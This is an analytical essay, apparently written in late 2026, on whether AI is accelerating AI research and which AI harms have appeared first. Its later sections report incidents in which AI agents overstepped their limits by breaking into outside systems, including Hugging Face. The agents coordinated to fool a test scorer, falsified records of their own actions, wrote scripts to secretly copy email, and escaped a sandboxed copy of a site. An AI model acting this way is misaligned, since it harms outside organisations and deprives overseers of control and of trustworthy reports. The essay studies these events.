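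But this reply does not show that humanity as a whole would lose power. If AI systems obeyed their owners, the owners could agree to stop the process, and those who owned the most AI would have the most say. Rule by a few people might then be more likely. For nobody to remain in control, the owners would also have to hand over their decisions, and either their AI systems would have to ignore or mislead them or competition would have to leave them no real choice. The argument for total human disempowerment is therefore weaker than the argument that most people would lose influence.

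Another objection is that people would notice and respond while they still had power. Governments could tax AI companies, pay everyone an income or reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that remedies depend on the institutions that AI is weakening, and that a country acting alone would fear falling behind others. The loss of power might also be hard to see, since people could be getting richer and receiving better services as it happened.

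How convincing this is depends on timing. In the example above, people still run nearly four fifths of the economy after 20 years, which would probably be enough to change the rules. Ten years later they run less than half. Gradual progress gives people more time to respond than a jump would, but it doesn't make clear when they must do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason for doubt. If people keep the work of specifying and checking what AI does, companies and governments will still need them. They expect markets to favour well-controlled AI because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about whether human work will stay necessary, and a long period of gradual progress would not settle that in advance.

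### Placing the views on a grid

Whether progress jumps matters, and so does whether development is concentrated. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, varies both. AI research either automates itself and speeds up or reaches a plateau, and development is either controlled by one dominant actor or spread among competitors. The table places the main views on that grid, which the Centre itself does not do.

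| | Spread among competitors | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stays gradual | The Plateau scenario; the open, competitive market that Narayanan and Kapoor favour | The Big AI scenario; the concentration of power that they fear |
| Progress turns rapid | The Take-off scenario; misuse and misalignment at the same time | One developer far ahead; the setting for an AI-enabled coup |

Gradual disempowerment could happen in either of the upper cells. Competition alone could drive it, while with concentration fewer people would have to give way. Big AI fits only loosely because five companies dominate in it rather than one.

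The Centre wrote two endings for each scenario, and both gradual scenarios can end badly. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an openly released model, and hackers then use uncensored versions of it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. In one ending of Big AI, companies stop serving the European Union in a dispute over regulation, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. Most of the harm comes from misuse in the first case and from concentrated corporate power in the second.

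Plateau also assumes that investors lose interest in ever-larger AI projects. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Funding has not run out yet, but progress could stay gradual even if it continues.

In *Take-off*, misuse occurs both before and after the jump. Once AI has almost fully automated research, terrorists use an openly released model to design and release a virus, and governments barely prevent an epidemic. In one ending, misaligned systems then seize control. In the other, AI makes the world richer and safer, but people merely approve its recommendations and many withdraw from public life. Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen without a jump.

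## Evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up

By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company, but nobody could show that each gain was speeding up the next. Some published figures measure the share of research work that AI does, others measure how much faster that work goes, and others measure how much faster AI itself improves.

AI can greatly speed up some research tasks while speeding up the whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on writing code and analysing results and 50 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does nearly all the coding and analysis and makes it 12 times as fast, that half shrinks to about four days. The project still takes about 54 days, so it is less than twice as fast as before.

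### How much of the work AI does

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed measurement, its R&D Automation Index. The index rates the company's own R&D on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90 percent, and no part of the work reached AL5.

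According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the rating. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that when Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against its staff's, they matched exactly 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude seems to judge about as well as a colleague would.

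An error of one level matters, though, because the 26 percent counts only work rated AL4. If Claude tended to rate AL3 work as AL4, the true share could be much lower. But a constant bias in the ratings would not produce the rise in Claude's share from 1 percent in March to 3, 12, 14, 22 and then 26 percent in August.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that measures of this kind ignore how AI changes what work a company does. If researchers have agents run hundreds of small checks that nobody would have run before, AI's share of the work goes up even if research goes no faster. Anthropic drew its list of tasks from July 2026, so the list includes any tasks that AI had made worthwhile by then. The index also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most 1.35 times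 as fast. The actual speed-up could be lower because supervising Claude takes time, or higher because Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead.

Anthropic's figures for code have the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The Decoder pointed out that the real productivity gain was unclear, since people still have to review the code.

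OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. This ratio doesn't measure how much the agents achieve, because an agent may produce far more or far less in an hour than a person does.

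OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Epoch AI's map of research work shows the same remaining gap. It divides a leading laboratory's work into 62 tasks and gives a best guess of how much AI typically does in each. In Globaia's summary, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs, but only helps people think when they choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what to release.

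AI has shown a few signs of progress on open-ended research. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than for the main conference. In some situations, AI has also been better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

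### How much faster people work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, when they used a model called Claude Mythos 5, the average estimate was about half that.

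METR gave these answers very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that people had answered with little effort and that a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had criticised an earlier staff survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

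Even accurate answers would need converting into a rate of progress, and people disagree about how to do that. Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which implies a gain of about 40-fold if employees were then four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this. Its author guesses that progress would double if everyone's labour went about five times as fast, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. By either conversion, employees who really were 12 times as productive would be making AI improve more than twice as fast. Direct measurements suggest it is improving about twice as fast, so the employees are probably overestimating their productivity.

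OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on opinions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one support team had stopped holding office hours. Agents seem to have removed some everyday delays, but the effect on the overall pace of research is unknown. OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

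### How much faster AI improves

Public test scores show how capable AI systems are, but not how much AI helps to develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and argues that only evidence from inside AI companies could show how much AI helps. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that evidence, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

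Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR did not take payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

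METR based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

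METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

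The estimate depends heavily on how analysts fit the trend. METR's own alternative fits gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an earlier example from Anthropic's data. Progress sped up 1.86 times if the faster trend began with the model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The later start gives a higher figure because the new trend then rests on very few models and includes one large jump.

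When METR added other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case its own figures overstate how fast AI in general is improving. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would make the lower figure misleading. Epoch AI's own index, which covers all developers, somewhat supports a modest speed-up. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year.

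Progress has sped up by this much before. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. It linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and to greater use of reinforcement learning. AI can't have been doing much of the research at the time, since even in early 2025 Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. A doubling in pace is therefore not enough to show that AI is improving itself. The important claim is METR's, that AI caused most of the recent doubling, and it is among the hardest to check.

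Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a single company.

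Anthropic's published estimates of its progress were lower than METR's, even though its plan to sell shares to the public might have given it a reason to exaggerate. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its research speed had less than doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

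In September, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

### A one-time gain or a loop

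Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argue in the publication Scheme that two explanations for a doubled pace of AI progress fit METR's data equally well. One is that AI tools gave researchers a large one-time boost, in which case the pace would settle at about two years of progress a year. The other is that each generation of AI is helping to build the next one sooner, in which case the pace would keep rising, and the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress in 2027 alone.

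In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, which points to a one-time gain for now. They made the estimate before METR had seen the newest models, and they thought the loop was getting stronger. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

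The news led some forecasters to change their estimates substantially. On 10 November the AI Futures Project put METR's findings into its own model and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a pace reached roughly five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, even its most bullish author had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4 percent.

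The update's six forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and choose research directions as well as its best people. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and they call the analysis highly preliminary.

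The same measurements are also consistent with a slower forecast. Globaia reports a reading in which superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if most of the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Naam estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, which would put a jump later still. Without using Anthropic's data, Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every three months. They find that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

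| Forecast | Expected date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | AI's help keeps growing and nobody slows down |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | The company meets its own goal |
| AI completes research projects lasting months (Chan and colleagues) | Mid-2028 | The length of tasks keeps doubling at its recent rate |
| Superintelligence, slower reading (Globaia) | About 2030 | The real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times |

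These milestones differ, so the dates do not all conflict. A superhuman researcher in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030 could both happen if limited computing power or long training runs slowed progress in between. The forecasts differ most on whether AI's help with research will keep growing, and a few more months of measurements would provide evidence on that.

### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how they thought automation would unfold. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration of 2026. The interviewers invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came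 from industry or non-profits. The interviewers found participants through published papers, conference workshops, professional contacts and other participants' recommendations.

People who accept an interview about automated AI research probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline, so the study can't show how common each view is. It is better evidence of how researchers reason. The first author alone developed the themes used to sort the answers, and Claude sorted some of the participants' positions into categories.

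Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. In the first, AI speeds up researchers, who still do and check the work. In the second, collaboration, AI handles parts of projects alone while people choose the direction. In the third, AI runs the full research cycle without people. The companies' measurements suggest that by late 2026 the companies had reached the second stage and were some way from the third.

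Participants disagreed about whether the last step would be hard. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a new idea could remove. Company researchers have seen more unpublished results, but they also work for firms that gain from optimism. Some academics said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could harm their reputations.

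Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well, since AI does most of the coding while people still choose among research directions.

### Signs that the second phase has begun

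The participants also named observations that would change their minds. One was AI that could complete a 40-hour task, which may already exist. METR's measure reached about 17 hours in April 2026 and was doubling every 129 days, a trend that would reach 40 hours around mid-September. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tests can't confirm this. Another participant suggested watching for AI that trains a small model almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. A third would look for AI that invents a better way to refine a model after its initial training and shows that it works at a realistic scale.

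The second phase requires both that AI do most of the research and that progress speed up sharply. The strongest sign of the first would be AI taking over the work people still keep for themselves, such as choosing what to study and allocating computing power. Anthropic's index could pass 50 percent while people still made all those choices, in which case people would still limit the pace of research.

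Checking the second condition requires measuring how the pace changes. If Anthropic's doubling was a one-time gain, its models should improve by about 30 points on its index over the next year. If the AI Futures Project is right about the feedback loop, they should improve by 60 to 75 points. That difference is large enough to detect, unless the tests become too easy to register further gains.

An even stronger sign would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration this way, but it is hard to observe now because the companies keep buying more chips.

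From her reading of METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish has promised an analysis of where the company stands. Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean the second phase had begun, because at a steady twofold pace, two years of progress would still take a year, far longer than in an intelligence explosion.

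People outside the companies have less evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms make each chip more valuable faster than factories can add chips. He also looks at AI companies' revenue. Both also depend on many other things, such as ordinary demand for AI products.

Public models may also be a poor guide. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve for internal use any AI that can speed up research, and four expected a public release. METR's assessment relied partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and most outsiders first heard of them in November.

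## Which harms have come first: the record of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 people used AI for espionage and fraud, and young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind their peers. AI agents also broke into outside organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. People still directed AI research throughout, so the two-phase division predicts that misuse and structural harm should account for most of the damage. Serious misuse did come before the break-ins, but only by months, and how well the prediction held up depends largely on whether the break-ins were misalignment or accidents.

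Such events can be sorted by who intended the harm, whether it reached anyone outside the developer, and how severe it was. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a monitor that classifies an event as an incident if it caused harm and as a hazard if it only could have. Experts' warnings about AI in nuclear command, for example, count as a hazard. AI generates the monitor's classifications, so they are not the OECD's official view.

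### Harm that people intended

The clearest case of serious misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported in November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations worldwide and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The attackers misled Claude about who they were.

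Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little detail to test the figures. Whatever Claude's true share of the work, people chose the targets and wanted the data, so the case is plainly misuse.

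Most misuse is much smaller. In November 2026, according to the OECD-hosted monitor, scammers in the Greek town of Kastoria used an AI-generated voice to imitate an elderly couple's daughter. The mother noticed something was wrong and locked one of the scammers in a room, and the couple lost no money. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes AI agent attacks directed by people as much more common than those the agents start themselves, though it gives no figures.

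People who argue that misuse comes first expect the worst harm in biology, where almost no harm has been recorded. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that cyberattacks are common, while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. Someone planning one of these rarer attacks has to get the materials, make the weapon and spread it without being caught. Biological weapons may be the exception, since many people could get the equipment and mainly lack the knowledge.

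Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI supplies that knowledge. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks like those needed to produce a virus, either with AI models or with ordinary internet access alone. In groups of about 76, four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five without it (6.6 percent), so the result gives no sign that AI helped.

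So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people somewhat or helped them a lot. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable. It is good evidence that AI had not made novices into competent virologists by the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about anything since.

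### The order of the declared thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced when their models reached the danger levels in their safety frameworks, or when the companies could no longer rule this out. Both companies' first such announcements concerned weapons.

| Date | Developer | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Adds protections to Claude Opus 4, as it cannot rule out serious help with chemical or biological weapons |
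| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Judges Claude Mythos 5 to be below its next level, for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Places GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cyberattacks |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Places GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement |

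The last entry comes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model is the first at that level that OpenAI has released publicly, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. As of early November, Anthropic had not said that it had crossed its own threshold for AI research.

OpenAI raised its risk level first for biology, then for cyberattacks and then for AI research, over 16 months. This fits the idea that a system becomes useful to criminals before it can automate its own development. But several of these changes were precautions, and OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the danger. It raised its biology level in the same summer that Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, so reaching a level is a reason for caution but does not show that anyone has been harmed.

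The order also can't show whether misalignment comes later, because none of these levels measures whether a model acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face four months before the company released any model at the High level for AI self-improvement.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Structural harm is hard to date because it has no single culprit and often no clear beginning. The best-documented candidate is the job market for young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier, the same economists had estimated a relative decline of 13 percent using the records of a large American payroll company. The 2026 paper did not find that AI had put large numbers of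 people out of work.

If AI is the cause, the harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. An employer who lets AI do a beginner's tasks and hires one fewer graduate has done nothing unusual, and the graduate would hardly be better off if the employer had behaved differently. Over time, too few people might gain the experience that senior jobs require, and no single employer has much reason to prevent this.

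Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Those companies employ many people in exposed jobs, such as programmers. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found essentially no effect on pay or hours.

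Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this in their earlier study by comparing workers of different ages and occupations within the same company, so a company-wide hiring freeze could not produce the gap by itself. They also found the gap outside the technology industry. But a freeze most affects people who have not been hired yet, and they are mostly young. The Danish and Yale studies are also older than the 19 percent figure and covered all ages, so they could have missed a change among beginners. The gap is real, but it is uncertain how much of it AI caused.

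### Agents that acted outside their instructions

The most serious harm without a human culprit began during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. Each AI agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness, but some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

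*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the METR and Redwood Research inquiry, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone, without communicating, had set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which exposed limited private data and gave the agents login details for the company's internal messaging platform. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computers.

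Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had no need to steal the answers, because the investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents had read a paper about the test, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

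Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused because nobody had asked it to touch Hugging Face, and a different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents volunteered to end their runs early so others could learn from the result.

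Agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and did so in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases they saw were small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents were targeting the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but the falsified records would still have misled a person reading them.

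The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They also missed a small part of the communication between the agents under investigation. Their account of the main motive rests on those agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

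OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages later that month. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

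OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of these runs, in which models entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dates from April 2026. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

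Three different models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar said 2026.
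- An unreleased research model attacked one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic saw this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three isolated cases can't establish that. The company later disclosed a fourth case. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed.

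Other developers had similar problems. Tribune Online reports that in May a Google Gemini model got out through a misconfigured test environment and entered the systems of three companies. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and reached an outside organisation. Cross adds that in a UK AI Security Institute study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

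Some of these failures happened outside hacking tests. In June an OpenAI research agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics, and in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so the case counts as a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD monitor's rule.

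### Misalignment, accident or both

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wrote while introducing Anthropic's disclosure that OpenAI had "accidentally exploited" Hugging Face in the July attack (Willison, 2026). OpenAI called its agents' actions misaligned. Anthropic considered its own cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, though it accepted that the line between the two is not sharp.

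The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes another employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both remarks rule out misuse, but a system can be misaligned without wanting to hurt anyone, for example if it aims to fool a scorer.

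Shah and colleagues class a harm as misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against its developer's wishes. By that test the Hugging Face attack was misalignment, since many agents recognised that it was out of bounds and continued. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. The attack's success also depended on error, because poor containment let the agents reach the outside world.

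Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The case of the research model that stopped was closest to a pure accident, because the model believed for most of the run that its targets were fictional. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse because it knew that the system was real, although in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 may be the hardest to classify because its false belief was convenient, and a person who talked himself into such a belief would probably seem negligent.

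People can also create the conditions for an attack without wanting one. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task in October 2026 and told them never to give up. About 40 of them probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential data. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The experimenters share the blame because they told the agents to persist, but their instructions did not mention hacking.

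The Hugging Face attack was also partly a structural harm if competition would have forced any company in OpenAI's place to run such tests with weak containment. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. But Anthropic said that checking its connections and watching its logs would have helped, and those are precautions a company can reasonably take, so particular organisations were at fault as well.

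*It's 2030*, written before the Hugging Face disclosure, argues that today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or ignore common-sense limits on it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. The attack on Hugging Face mostly fits this description, because it grew out of attempts to pass the test. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and login details for the group.

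That weakens one reassurance in the essay, which argues that if misalignment is bounded, a model assigned to monitor another will not conspire with it, because each pursues its own task. The agents in July had different tasks and cooperated anyway. But they were all trying to fool the same scorer, so the incident doesn't show that a monitor that wasn't trying to fool the scorer would have joined them.

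According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent inquiries to establish whether misbehaviour began in particular training runs, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

The table sorts the main events by the three questions. In the last column, only the espionage, the fraud and the email scripts are easy to classify.

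| Event | Who intended the harm | Reached outsiders | Known harm | Closest kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | A state-sponsored group | Yes | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Misuse |
| Voice fraud in Kastoria, 2026 | Scammers | Yes | None; the couple foiled it | Misuse |
| Employment gap for young workers | Nobody | Yes | Fewer jobs in exposed occupations; cause in dispute | Structural |
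| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | No person; many agents knew it was out of bounds | Yes | Limited private data and login details exposed | Misalignment, with poor containment |
| Anthropic's first three disclosures, 2026 | No person; models mostly believed they were in a simulation | Yes | Real data exposed; malicious software on 15 systems | Accident, partly misalignment |
| Email scripts at OpenAI, 2026 | No person; the agent wrote scripts for secret copying | No | None | Misalignment |

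If all the agent incidents were accidents, then misalignment has done no damage so far, and the prediction about the first phase is still partly right. But accidents would then account for much of the known harm, whereas the usual view is that they dominate neither phase.

Only seven months separate the discovery of the espionage campaign from the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins. If the Hugging Face attack was a case of misalignment, misaligned systems were already doing damage while people still directed AI research. The prediction could then hold only in a weaker form, in which misalignment starts early but becomes the largest danger later.

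The classification therefore affects whether misalignment counts as having arrived early, but whether it already rivals misuse depends on how severe the harm was. The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack both ended in break-ins at a small number of organisations. The spies presumably kept and used what they stole, while the agents sought data only to pass a test, so the espionage probably did more lasting harm. No one has publicly measured the damage from either.

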